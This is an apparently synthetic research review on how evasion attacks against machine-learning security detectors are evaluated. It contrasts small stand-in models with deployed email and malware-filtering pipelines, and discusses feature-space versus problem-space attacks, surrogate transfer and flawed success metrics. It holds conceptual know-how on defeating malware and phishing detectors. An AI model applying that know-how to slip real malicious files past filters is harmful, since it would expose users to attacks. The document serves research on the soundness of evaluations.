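# Toy systems and real deployments in evaluating attacks on machine-learning security tools

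## Machine-learning detectors, evasion attacks and the reasons for using stand-ins

Many security products use a machine-learning detector, a program that labels a file, web page, message or stretch of network traffic as malicious or benign. The detector learns its rule from labelled examples, whereas older antivirus programs compared files with a list of known threats. Attackers alter their malicious inputs until the detector labels them benign, and researchers have studied such alterations for more than twenty years. In most of this research, though, the researchers attack a stand-in, a detector they trained themselves or borrowed from other researchers to use in place of a product that people rely on. Researchers disagree about how much an attack on a stand-in reveals about a product.

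### The detectors and the systems around them

Static malware detectors examine a file without running it. Some use a set of measurements taken from the file. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes each Windows program with 30 numbers, including its size, several statistics on its bytes and a count of the functions it imports. Other static detectors take in the raw bytes. One of these is MalConv, a neural network targeted in *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on Windows malware detectors. Behavioural detectors run the file in an isolated environment, or sandbox, and record what it does. Google's *Gmail Security Sandbox overview* lists warning signs that include attempts to modify system files and connections to suspicious servers. Phishing-page filters look for web pages that imitate a bank or a login screen, spam filters examine the wording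 and origin of messages, and network intrusion detectors label traffic using measurements of connections.

These usually work together. Suppose an attacker emails an accounts clerk an invoice containing a malicious script, and the clerk's employer uses Microsoft's email service. Microsoft's documentation for Defender for Office 365 describes four phases of filtering. The service first checks the reputation of the sending address and domain, and blocks messages from known bad sources. It then authenticates the sender and looks for impersonation, partly by comparing the message with the clerk's usual correspondence. It examines the contents only in the third phase. It determines the attachment's true type regardless of the file name, scans it with an antivirus engine, applies machine-learning models to the message's header, text and links, and opens the attachment in a sandbox. In the fourth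 phase, after delivery, the service can still remove the message from the clerk's mailbox.

This is a pipeline, a series of stages in which each stage receives only what the earlier ones passed on. The details vary. Microsoft's customers can configure many of the stages, and the Gmail sandbox is off by default. Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020) describes a deep-learning scanner that runs alongside older scanners, with a single decision engine combining their results. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a commercial phishing-page detector that sends uncertain cases to human analysts. The deployed system is everything between the attacker's input and the clerk, including filters, models, rules, human review and updates, so a researcher who trains one model and attacks it has reproduced only one part of the system.

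### Altered numbers and working files

An evasion attack changes a malicious input so that a trained detector labels it benign, while the input still does its harm. For example, a spammer might reword an advertisement until it gets through the filter with its sales pitch intact. An attack must meet both conditions to succeed, but a good deal of research shows only that the detector mislabeled the input.

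The reason lies in how detectors represent their inputs. Let *z* be a file and let φ be the procedure that turns it into a list of numbers, so that *x* = φ(*z*). A feature-space attack looks for a change δ to this list, within some limits, such that the detector labels *x* + δ benign. For example, it might raise the entry for "imported functions" from 12 to 40 without modifying a program. A problem-space attack changes the file itself and produces a real file that somebody could send.

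Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave this distinction its standard form. They set out four constraints that a problem-space attack has to state and meet:

- which changes the attacker is able to make at all, for instance only additions
- which functions of the original the altered object must keep, as shown by tests
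- how plausible the object must look to a person who inspects it
- which automatic processing it must survive before it gets to the model, such as the removal of unused code.

Meeting these constraints requires extra changes to the file. If an attacker adds a function call to a program, the program also needs valid parameters for the call and the libraries behind it, and those additions alter other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting feature changes side-effect features and write them as η, so the altered file has the features *x* + δ + η instead of the intended *x* + δ. The attacker generally cannot compute η in advance, and η may raise or lower the detector's score.

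A feature-space attack is necessary for a problem-space attack but not sufficient. Any working file that evades the detector has a list of numbers that evades it too, but a list of numbers that evades the detector may not correspond to any working file. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a feature-space attack is sufficient when the attacker knows valid transformations that produce any permitted change in the features. This condition roughly holds for images, where an attacker can set every pixel separately, but not for software.

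The gap appears in current experiments. *PhantomCall* includes a comparison with an earlier feature-space attack, which produces altered control-flow graphs but no programs. The comparison could cover only the graph-based detector, because MalConv needs a program's bytes as input. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the six years before 2019. Roughly 40 of these were on malware, and many of those were confined to feature space.

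### What the attacker knows

White-box access means knowing the target model's parameters, as when researchers attack a model saved on their own computer. Black-box access means seeing at most the model's answers, as when someone uploads files to an online scanner and reads the verdicts. Gray-box access is anything in between, such as knowing which measurements a detector uses but not how it weighs them.

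White-box access matters because it lets an attacker compute gradients, which show how the detector's score would respond to a small change in each input number and therefore which changes can help evade detection. An attacker without access to the target can train or obtain another model, called a surrogate, and use its gradients instead. An attack prepared on the surrogate transfers if it also works on the target. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, gives the example of decision trees and random forests, which have no usable gradients but can be attacked using a differentiable surrogate.

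Surrogates and stand-ins are easy to confuse because both are usually small models on a researcher's machine, but they have different roles. Alevcan and colleagues chose a random forest of 200 decision trees as their target to emulate detectors in production, so the forest is their stand-in. They then trained a neural network on the forest's outputs and prepared their attacks on it, so the network is their surrogate. They measured how well the attacks transferred from the network to the forest, which is a separate question from whether attacks would transfer from the forest to a product.

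### Error rates and success rates

The true-positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that a detector flags, so flagging 99 of 100 infected files gives a rate of 99%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags, so flagging 100 of 10,000 clean files gives a rate of 1%. Most detectors produce a score and compare it with a threshold, and a threshold that catches more malicious inputs generally also flags more benign ones. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) use these figures in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* to show why a false-positive rate of 1% can be far too high. If there are 100 clean files for every infected one, the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. A product that interrupts people's mail needs a much lower false-positive rate, so its threshold lets more malicious files through even without an attack.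 An evasion result for a detector with a different threshold therefore describes a different target from that product.

Attack success rate is the share of attempted evasions that succeed, so 30 successes in 100 attempts is 30%. Studies differ in what they count as an attempt. Alevcan and colleagues define the rate as the proportion of test examples that the detector labels wrongly after the attack. Their forest correctly labelled 88.2% of unaltered examples, so an attack that changed nothing would score 11.8% if the formula is taken literally. The test set in *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, holds only malware that every target classifier detects beforehand, so the same attack would score zero. The two studies' rates should not appear in one table without a note explaining this difference.

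Studies also define success differently. In one, an attack succeeds if it changes the label given to a list of numbers. In another, the altered file must still run its malicious code. In a test of a whole email service, a working attachment would have to reach the clerk's inbox.

### Where the practice came from

NIST traces evasion attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two 2004 studies of linear classifiers in spam filters, one by Dalvi and colleagues and the other by Lowd and Meek. In 2013, two groups independently used the method that shaped later research, which was to search with gradients for inputs that a model would get wrong. Szegedy and colleagues worked on images, and Biggio and colleagues worked on malware.

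Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) mainly studied malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper posted online four years later. They collected 500 malicious and 500 benign files, split them at random into training and test halves five times, and trained several standard types of classifier on counts of the structural keywords in each file. The attack could only add keywords, because removing content tends to break a PDF. They held the false-positive rate at 0.5% and recorded how many malicious files escaped detection as the permitted number of additions rose from 0 to 50.

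Linear classifiers almost always failed after five to ten additions. An attacker with limited knowledge, who had to train a surrogate on just 100 files, did only slightly worse than one with full knowledge of the target. Neural networks at first looked much more robust, largely because of a weakness in the search. Far from the boundary between the two labels, a network's score was nearly flat, so the search had almost no slope to follow and stopped. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards the region where benign files lie, it found evasions that the plain version had missed.

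That last result shows why small systems are useful. The researchers could see the score at every step, so they could tell whether an attack failed because the detector was strong or because the attack had stalled. They could not have told the difference against a product that returns only "blocked" or "delivered". However, the experiment provides no evidence about how many malicious PDFs would have reached a user. The attack operated on keyword counts, which Biggio and colleagues considered straightforward to turn back into real files, and there was no sandbox or sender check around the classifiers.

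Researchers still use stand-ins. *PhantomCall* uses research models pretrained on 210,251 Windows programs for two of its three targets, and *REPLICANT* targets seven research classifiers. Having more targets and more training data makes it less likely that a result is an accident of one small model, but neither turns a research model into a deployed system.

### Why researchers build their own detectors

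The plainest reason for using stand-ins is lack of access. Vendors keep their models closed, and some products give outsiders nothing to query. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that attackers on network intrusion detectors have neither the deployed model's gradients nor an interface meant for outside queries, and gives this as a reason to doubt that gradient-based attacks are practical there at all. Real attackers therefore can't do to the product what researchers do to the stand-in. The usual reply is that attackers can use surrogates, but those attacks work only if they transfer from the surrogate to the deployed model.

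Licences add to the difficulty, though perhaps less than their wording suggests. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* reproduces a clause in which the security company Network Associates barred customers from disclosing benchmark results without its written approval. A New York court ruled against the company, but eWeek's *Score One for Benchmarks* reported that such terms had long discouraged smaller publications, many of which gave in to pressure. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian organisation that tests antivirus products, describes a vendor that publicly threatened to sue one of its partners over a test, and licences that claim control over the publication of results. Such threats and terms may deter a doctoral student, even if an established testing laboratory can disregard them.

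Criminal law matters most for hosted services, because they run on someone else's computers. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, and Computer Weekly reports that British security professionals worry this criminalises some of their ordinary work. In February 2026 an opposition amendment, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), would have required ministers to review whether a defence for legitimate research was needed. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the British government, told The Record that the government's own proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. Portugal has a safe harbour for researchers who act in good faith, but according to HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* it excludes phishing and installing malware. Live tests of phishing filters and malware scanners would involve activities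 close to these.

Testing a live system can also put its users at risk. To test an email service from end to end, a researcher has to send something harmful through it, and if the attack succeeds, the harmful item reaches a person. Arp and colleagues recommend deploying systems in realistic conditions where possible but concede that ethics and privacy sometimes rule it out. Test accounts reduce the danger, but they lack the correspondence history on which some of the filtering depends.

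Products also change between runs, sometimes because of the test. When Microsoft's service detects a malicious attachment, it adds a fingerprint of the file to a reputation list and blocks that file across all of Office 365. A researcher who resends the file the next day is therefore testing a different system. The threats change too. Google reported that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from day to day. In an old licence text, McAfee gives frequent updates as the reason testers should contact the company before running benchmarks.

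A stand-in has none of these problems. It provides gradients, and it stays the same until the researcher changes it, so the researcher can alter one thing, such as the training data or the threshold, and attribute any difference in the results to that change. It is also quick to run again. The whole experiment by Alevcan and colleagues takes under 15 minutes on ordinary hardware, with its random choices fixed in advance so that others can repeat it. White-box attacks on a stand-in also show what a worst-case attacker could do, which NIST gives as the main reason for studying such attacks. If a defence withstands an attacker who knows everything about it, it does not depend on a secret that may leak.

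Several researchers who have worked with deployed systems think the field relies too heavily on these advantages. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users. The weaknesses they found often lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and a single-model stand-in has no such code. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) ends by urging researchers to find and attack real systems instead of imagined ones. Arp and colleagues accept controlled experiments for examining specific aspects of a method, but object when a study stays in the laboratory without discussing its practical limits. They found that problem, at least in part, in more than half of the 30 leading security papers they reviewed.

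### Two uses and three strengths of claim

Much of this disagreement eases once the purpose of the stand-in is clear. A researcher may use one to study a mechanism, such as why an attack stalls on neural networks or whether side-effect features weaken an evasion. The small system is then the proper object of study. A researcher may instead use a stand-in to predict what a product will do, in which case it has to resemble the product in the respects that determine the outcome. Reports often switch from one use to the other between the experiment and the conclusion.

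The two uses require claims of different strength. A study of a mechanism often needs only an existence claim, which is that a weakness can occur, for example that adding content alone can make a static detector pass a malicious PDF. One sound demonstration establishes this for the detector tested. Extending the claim to a product requires showing the weakness in that product, or showing that the product shares the property that caused it.

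A ranking claim is that one attack works better than another, or that one defence holds up better. A ranking within the testbed (the detector, data, attacker's access, constraints and measure of success) can help explain a mechanism. But a company choosing between two defences needs a ranking that also holds in the deployed system, where later stages can reverse it. For example, attack A might get 60 of 100 files past a model while attack B gets 40. If a sandbox then stops 95% of A's remaining files and 80% of B's, three of A's files reach the user and eight of B's.

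A rate claim is a claim that a given share of attacks will succeed. Forecasting how many malicious attachments will reach inboxes requires one. Rate claims need the most realistic testbeds, because the threshold, the other stages, the mix of attacks and the number of tries must all match those in use. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time gives an attacker with 20 independent tries a 64% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ is about 0.64. But tries against a real service are seldom independent, because a service that catches the first file may block the rest. Evtimov and colleagues observed that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component thoroughly, so the way a test treats repeated attempts can determine the rate it finds.

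This report therefore examines whether a deployed system has the same weakness as its stand-in, whether the attack that works better on the stand-in also works better on the deployed system, and whether attacks succeed at close to the laboratory rate. It also examines the conditions under which each of these claims holds.

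## Experiments on small custom detectors

In a typical experiment on a small custom detector, researchers train the detector on part of a public dataset, attack it with altered versions of the remaining data, and report how often it makes mistakes. Alevcan and colleagues did this in their attack on a random forest, and published enough figures for readers to check what the result supports.

### One attack on one random forest

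Alevcan and colleagues used 9,693 Windows programs for training and 1,195 for testing, all from EMBER2018, a public dataset for malware detectors. About half were malicious. They rescaled each of the 30 numbers describing a program to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The random forest, which stood in for production detectors, labelled 88.2% of the test programs correctly. Their surrogate, a neural network with two small hidden layers, labelled 74.0% correctly.

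Alevcan and colleagues then prepared two attacks on the network, both using the gradient of its error *L* with respect to the inputs. The one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*), which moves every number by ε in whichever direction increases the error. The iterative attack, projected gradient descent, takes ten steps of size ε/4, recalculating the gradient at each step and keeping every number within ε of its starting value. They ran both attacks with eight values of ε between 0.01 and 0.20 standard deviations and gave the altered numbers to the forest.

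The one-step attack did better at every value of ε. Its success rate peaked at 52.9%, against 45.2% for the iterative attack. Alevcan and colleagues found this counterintuitive, because the iterative attack is normally stronger. They suggest that the iterative attack overfits to the network and so transfers badly to the forest.

Their figures do not allow a proper test of that explanation. They report a transfer score, defined as the success rate against the forest divided by the success rate against the network. The published scores imply a success rate against the network of about 66% for both attacks at all eight values of ε. Yet they also report that this rate rose with ε. Perhaps they divided by one fixed number throughout, in which case the transfer score is just the success rate against the forest on another scale.

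They also report that the difference between the attacks is statistically significant (p < 0.002). But the test compares success rates across the eight values of ε, all measured with the same forest, network and test programs. It does not show whether the one-step attack would still succeed more often if they retrained the models with a different random seed.

Another small experiment produced the opposite ranking. In *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations*, Irawan and Atmajaya (2026) found that the iterative attack consistently outperformed the one-step attack. Their attacker had white-box access to the detectors, so the adversarial examples did not have to transfer from another model, and both results may well be correct. Alevcan and colleagues nonetheless recommend single-step attacks as the preferred method for testing deployed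 detectors, based on evidence from one pair of small models.

Alevcan and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can check whether the ranking holds with a different seed, network or type of detector.

### The forest's false alarms and ordinary errors

Alevcan and colleagues do not report the forest's false-positive rate, but it follows from two figures that they do report. The forest's recall, which is another name for the true-positive rate (TPR), is 0.8932. Its precision, the share of flagged programs that really are malicious, is 0.8765. If the test set holds equal numbers of malicious and clean programs, the false-positive rate (FPR) satisfies

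precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR)

and therefore

FPR = TPR × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.8932 × 0.1235 / 0.8765 ≈ 0.126.

The forest wrongly flags about 12.6% of clean programs. The reported accuracy implies a similar rate, 12.9%, so the estimate is fairly reliable. If the clerk's employer received 1,000 clean attachments a day, this detector would block about 126 of them. Biggio and colleagues, by comparison, held their false-positive rate at 0.5%.

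This means the 52.9% could be too low or too high for a product. Raising the forest's threshold to reduce the false alarms would put it closer to the scores of the malware it still caught, so that malware would need less alteration to evade detection. But a vendor would more likely train a better model on far more data, which might make the attack harder.

A separate problem is that the success rate includes the forest's ordinary errors, as its formula implies and the published figures confirm. At ε = 0.15, the one-step attack had a success rate of 52.9% and the forest's accuracy was 47.1%, which add up to 100%. The success rate without any attack should therefore be 11.8%, but the paper's table gives it as zero.

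The formula also counts it as a success when the forest labels a clean program malicious after the attack. The precision and recall for the one-step attack imply that the forest flagged about half of the altered clean programs. These false alarms make up nearly half of the reported successes, although an attacker gains nothing by making a harmless program look malicious.

The true-positive rate is a better guide to evasion. The forest flagged 89.3% of malicious programs before the attack, 47.5% after the one-step attack and 56.4% after the iterative attack with the same ε. The one-step attack therefore reduced the number of malicious programs detected by 47%, and the iterative attack reduced it by 37%. The one-step attack still ranks as the more effective, and the results still show that small changes to these 30 numbers can defeat this forest, but the evasion rate needs restating.

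### Altered numbers and working files on the same detector

Even the corrected figures come from altering lists of measurements rather than the programs themselves. The one-step attack shifts every measurement by a fraction of a standard deviation, so yes-or-no entries, such as whether the program has a digital signature, end up with values that no real program could have. Alevcan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not turn the altered numbers back into programs and describe their results as an upper bound.

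Much of an attack's apparent success can come from inputs that could not occur in practice. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks on network intrusion detectors often produce inputs that violate the limits on single features or the relationships between features. Restricting the attacks to valid inputs reduced their severity rates by 52% to 99.8% in most cases.

Calling the results on the forest an "upper bound" may still be too strong. Alevcan and colleagues chose the limit on ε themselves, and a real attacker has no reason to keep a program's size within a fifth of a standard deviation of the original. Although an attacker with working files faces constraints that were left out of the experiment, they also have options that it did not allow.

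The best way to measure the difference is to run both kinds of attack on the same detectors. The Robust Android Malware Detection Competition, which a European research project organised in 2025, had a separate track for each kind. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) report the results in *DeepTrust*, including those of their own detector, which has the same name. The training set held 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the test set held 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. Detectors qualified only if their false-positive rate was at most 1%, and each attack could change at most 100 features. The table gives the share of malicious apps that each detector flagged.

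| Detector | No attack | Feature-space attack | Problem-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | about 59% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Drebin is a widely used research detector from 2014 that gives each feature of an app a weight and adds up the weights. SecSVM and SVM-CB are hardened versions of Drebin. C-PCT is a neural network that learns from successive batches of data.

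Every detector caught more malware under the problem-space attack, which had to produce a real app, than under the feature-space attack, but the size of the difference varied widely. Drebin failed almost completely under both, whereas DeepTrust lost most of its detections under the feature-space attack and almost none under the problem-space attack. The ranking also changed. SecSVM came second under the feature-space attack, but C-PCT, which had caught almost nothing there, came second under the problem-space attack. A company choosing between those two on the feature-space results would have picked SecSVM, which did worse against real apps.

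Besides having to produce a working app, the problem-space attacker knew neither the detector's features nor its model, whereas the feature-space attacker knew the features. Both could see the detector's scores. The problem-space attacker also had to build a new app for every attempt, which made searching much slower. This matters especially for DeepTrust, which passes each app through a sequence of models to hinder attackers who search step by step. Its 77.7% could mean that few evasive apps exist within the limit of 100 changes, or that the search stalled, as it did on the neural networks of Biggio and colleagues.

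A stronger attack can narrow the gap. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) attacked Drebin and SecSVM with white-box access, using 100 malicious apps that the detectors had caught. Their problem-space attack evaded both detectors every time, as did a feature-space attack run for comparison. The working apps needed only a handful of feature changes on average. The data and the attacker's access differ from those in the competition, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, in this case the feature-space result matched what an attacker could do with real apps, and SecSVM's small advantage in the competition did not hold against an attacker who knew the model.

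The result for SecSVM also shows what small experiments can settle. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) proposed SecSVM as a more secure version of Drebin. SecSVM spreads its weight more evenly over the features, so an attacker has to change more of them. One sound laboratory attack can show whether that is enough to stop a capable attacker, because the question is about the model itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* calls for attacks on real systems, but that call has less force when the aim is to refute a defence. If a defence fails on the research model for which its designers proposed it, we can reject the claim that it is robust without testing a product.

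Small experiments also let researchers check one another's attacks. When Scano and colleagues reran a problem-space attack published by Pierazzi and colleagues, the original code built only 4 of 100 apps against Drebin and none against SecSVM. After a first repair, the code built all 100 apps and they installed correctly, but none of the 50 that Scano and colleagues then ran worked properly. After a second repair, all 50 ran, but fewer than 40 still behaved like the original malware. With Scano and colleagues' own attack, 46 of 50 did. Many earlier studies tested only whether an altered app installs and starts, so they may have counted broken malware as successful evasions. Scano and colleagues could find these failures because they had both the code and the target detectors.

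### Attackers with different amounts of access

Alevcan and colleagues let their attacker collect the forest's predictions on a whole training set, and the competition let attackers see scores. Many real attackers can get neither. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) varied the attacker's access.

Apruzzese and colleagues built 18 detectors of phishing pages from two datasets, three learning algorithms and three sets of features (the page's address, its content, or both). They then ran 12 attacks. The weakest attacker could only edit the phishing page, knew some of the features that the detector used, and could not see the detector's verdicts. Stronger attackers knew part of the code that computes the features, or could tamper with the features inside the detector, either while it computed them or just before they reached the model. The researchers repeated everything 50 times with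 fresh random samples, training 900 models in all, to separate real effects from chance.

They consider the weakest attacker the most realistic because phishing is a cheap business. Most attempts fail anyway, and a page that evades the detector will soon end up on a blocklist, so most phishers have little reason to attempt a sophisticated evasion. Earlier researchers who reverse-engineered a client-side phishing filter needed more than 24 hours of constant queries.

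The realistic attacks reduced detection by 3 to 10%, according to the study's summary. Six of the 18 detectors used both address and content, and Apruzzese and colleagues treat these as the main ones. The most thorough of the realistic attacks significantly weakened five of these six but had no detectable effect on the other, a random forest (p = 0.22).

The detectors behind the summary figure varied widely. On one dataset, a logistic regression fell from catching 86% of phishing pages to catching 36%, while a random forest and a neural network trained on the same pages fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. A random forest that used only the pages' addresses improved, catching 56% of the original pages and about 84% of the altered ones, because an attacker who edits blindly can make a page look more suspicious. Someone who had built only one of these detectors could have reported a large decline,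 a modest one or none. The same uncertainty applies to the result from Alevcan and colleagues, who tested a single forest.

Apruzzese and colleagues warn against dismissing the small declines. Phishers create thousands of pages a day and can apply these edits in seconds, so even a difference of one percentage point may let a harmful page through. This is a fair point about attackers' effort, but a forecast would also need to account for the number of pages, the other filters and the behaviour of users, which the experiment does not include.

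The study also compares changes to pages with changes to features. Attackers who could alter the features just before they reached the model defeated most of the main detectors, while page edits did much less damage. But for some detectors, page edits did about as much damage as feature changes made during preprocessing, and for one neural network they did more. Apruzzese and colleagues had to predict how an edit would alter the features, and their predictions were sometimes wrong. These results are further evidence that a feature-space result is not necessarily an upper bound on the damage page edits can do.

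Contrary to Pierazzi and colleagues, they conclude from this framework that earlier feature-space studies are valid if the attacker can write to the detector's internal data, because it then doesn't matter whether any real page corresponds to the altered features. For example, malware that already controls a laptop might tamper with a phishing filter that runs on it. The argument is sound, but it changes what those studies are about. An attacker with that much control might overwrite the verdict instead, and the clerk's correspondents have no such control over an email service.

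### Flaws in data and evaluation

Arp and colleagues looked for weaknesses of this kind across security research that uses machine learning. They defined ten pitfalls: unrepresentative samples, inaccurate labels, training with information unavailable in practice, spurious correlations, tuning on the test data, missing baselines, unsuitable performance measures, ignoring how rare attacks are, laboratory-only evaluation and inappropriate threat models. Two reviewers then checked each of 30 papers from the four leading security conferences.

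The study found a laboratory-only evaluation in 47% of the papers and an inappropriate threat model in 17%. Each figure rises above 50% if papers that only partly had the pitfall are included. A threat model counted as inappropriate if the researchers neglected attacks on the machine learning itself. The most common pitfall was unrepresentative data, at 60%. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. A shorter version of the study, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), repeats these figures.

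Most of the 30 papers propose detectors or other tools, so the percentages do not show how often studies of evasion attacks go wrong, but they do suggest that the problem is general. Of the papers' authors, 49 answered a survey about the findings, and 92% of those said that laboratory-only evaluations are common in security papers. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a similar review of security research on large language models, found that every paper had at least one pitfall and that only 15.7% of the pitfalls were discussed.

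Arp and colleagues also measured how much damage some of the pitfalls do. In one experiment, they combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores and trained a classifier on Drebin's features. They then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious ones from Google Play. The true-positive rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. A web address belonging to Google Play was one of the five strongest signs of a benign app, because the classifier had partly learned to tell which store an app came from.

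An evasion attack exploits whatever the detector has learned. If a stand-in detector relies on an app's origin, an attack may succeed by disguising that origin, and researchers would learn little from it about a product trained on more representative data.

Arp and colleagues' experiment is itself a small laboratory study. They could identify the cause because they changed only the source of the malware and kept the benign apps, features and learning algorithm the same. *More Is Never Less* (2026), a study of attacks that only add content, uses Android detectors because they allow the same kind of control. Linear, tree-based and neural detectors can all work from Drebin's features, so the researchers could change only how the detector represents those features. They also had 224,965 dated apps from a single store, which avoids the mixture of sources that misled Arp and colleagues' classifier.

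A controlled experiment is much more useful when researchers work out which way each of its simplifications pushes the result. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) does this for network intrusion detectors. Its attacks work only in feature space, and they change some measurements that depend partly on the victim's replies, which a real attacker controls only indirectly. The paper notes that a more restricted attacker would make the detectors look more robust and widen the gap it reports, so this simplification cannot have created the gap. It also identifies a possible error in the opposite direction. The researchers tested the tree-based detectors with an exact search on a limited sample of traffic, but for the neural detectors they used searches that can miss a successful attack, so the neural detectors may be less robust than their scores suggest.

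## When an attack built on one model works on another

Attackers who prepare an attack on a surrogate hope that it transfers to the product. Researchers who test stand-ins rely on a similar hope, because their results may apply only to the laboratory model unless attacks on one model tend to work on others.

### The arithmetic of transfer

A model's loss measures how far its output is from the input's true label. Raising the loss on a malicious file makes the detector more likely to label it benign.

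Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much an attack prepared on a surrogate raises the target's loss. They treat the loss as a straight slope near the original input. Let *g* be the gradient of the target's loss, with one entry for each input number, and *ĝ* the gradient of the surrogate's loss. Let ε be the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker moves the input by ε in the direction of *ĝ*, where the surrogate's loss rises fastest. The target's loss then rises by

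Δℓ ≈ ε (*ĝ* · *g*) / ‖*ĝ*‖ = ε ‖*g*‖ cos θ ≤ ε ‖*g*‖

Here *ĝ* · *g* is the sum of the products of matching entries, ‖*g*‖ is the length of *g*, and θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attack built on the target itself would do damage of ε ‖*g*‖. The cosine of θ, known as gradient alignment, is the fraction of that damage that the transferred attack does.

Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the attacker may move the input a distance of 0.1. An attack on the target itself changes the two input numbers by 0.06 and 0.08, and raises the loss by 0.06 × 3 + 0.08 × 4 = 0.50. An attack prepared on a surrogate with gradient (4, 3) changes them by 0.08 and 0.06, and raises the target's loss by 0.48, or 96% as much. If the surrogate's gradient is (4, −3), the changes are 0.08 and −0.06, and the target's loss does not rise because their effects cancel.

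Alignment also depends on which changes the attacker can make. The table extends the example to an attacker who changes both numbers by 0.1, as the fast gradient sign method does, and to one who can change only a single number by 0.1. Each entry is the rise in the target's loss.

| Attack prepared on | Total change of 0.1 | Both numbers changed by 0.1 | One number changed by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
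| The target, gradient (3, 4) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Surrogate, gradient (4, 3) | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Surrogate, gradient (4, −3) | 0 | −0.10 | 0.30 |

The surrogate with gradient (4, −3) does not help the attack under the first limit and harms it under the second. When the attacker can change only one number, this surrogate works as well as the other, because both lead the attacker to change the same number. Attacks on malware detectors are often like this last case, since the attacker only adds a few features.

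A rise in the loss does not necessarily change the detector's verdict. If a file escapes detection when its loss rises by 0.49, the direct attack with a total change of 0.1 succeeds, but the attack prepared on the surrogate with gradient (4, 3) fails, even though it raises the loss by 96% as much. If a rise of 0.3 is enough, both succeed. Success rates can therefore fall much more or much less than alignment does, depending on how far the malicious files are from the detector's threshold.

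The gradient's length, ‖*g*‖, depends only on the target. Demontis and colleagues compared models of the same type trained with weak and strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. The weakly regularised models had larger gradients and were easier to evade. Attacks may therefore transfer well between two research models because the target is fragile, and a vendor's model may not be fragile in the same way.

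They tested the theory on handwritten 8s and 9s, using 5,900 images to train each target and a separate 5,900 to train each surrogate. Alignment correlated significantly with the share of the direct attack's effect that transferred. Strongly regularised surrogates worked better on average, because their loss varied less from one training sample to the next. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as the rest. Calculating alignment requires the target's gradients, so the formula can be used to explain why an attack transferred between two laboratory models, but not to predict transfer to a product whose vendor keeps the model closed.

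### Large steps, trees and yes-or-no features

The formula assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the whole distance the attacker moves the input. With the loss Demontis and colleagues use, it is exactly linear for a linear detector such as Drebin, however large the change. For a neural network, it may be nearly linear only for small changes, because the gradient can change over a long step.

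A decision tree has no usable gradient because it compares features with thresholds, so its output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. One tree in the digit experiment checked whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, and the tree gave the wrong answer. Attacks prepared on most of the other models defeated random forests with small changes, because altering nearly every pixel is likely to cross a threshold somewhere in each tree.

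Many security features have only two values. An app either requests a permission or does not, so an attacker can't change that feature by 0.1. Demontis and colleagues repeated their experiment on Drebin's data, with the false-positive rate fixed at 0.5% and an attack that could add up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps. Their main findings held, but the random forests were much more robust than in the earlier experiment, because an attack that alters a few features seldom affects every tree. The same type of detector looked weak or strong depending on which changes the attacker could make. The attack modified only the apps' feature vectors, not the apps themselves.

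### Attacks on four commercial image services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested whether such laboratory findings hold for deployed models. They attacked Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. These services label pictures for paying customers and are not security products, but the researchers did not know their models or training data, just as an attacker would not know a security vendor's.

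The researchers varied the surrogate's architecture, depth, training data and pretraining (earlier training on a larger collection), and combined these with nine attack algorithms to make 180 settings. They applied each setting to 200 original images, producing 36,000 altered images for each of two tasks. The tasks were to name the object in a picture and to classify a face as male or female, though Google's service did not offer the second.

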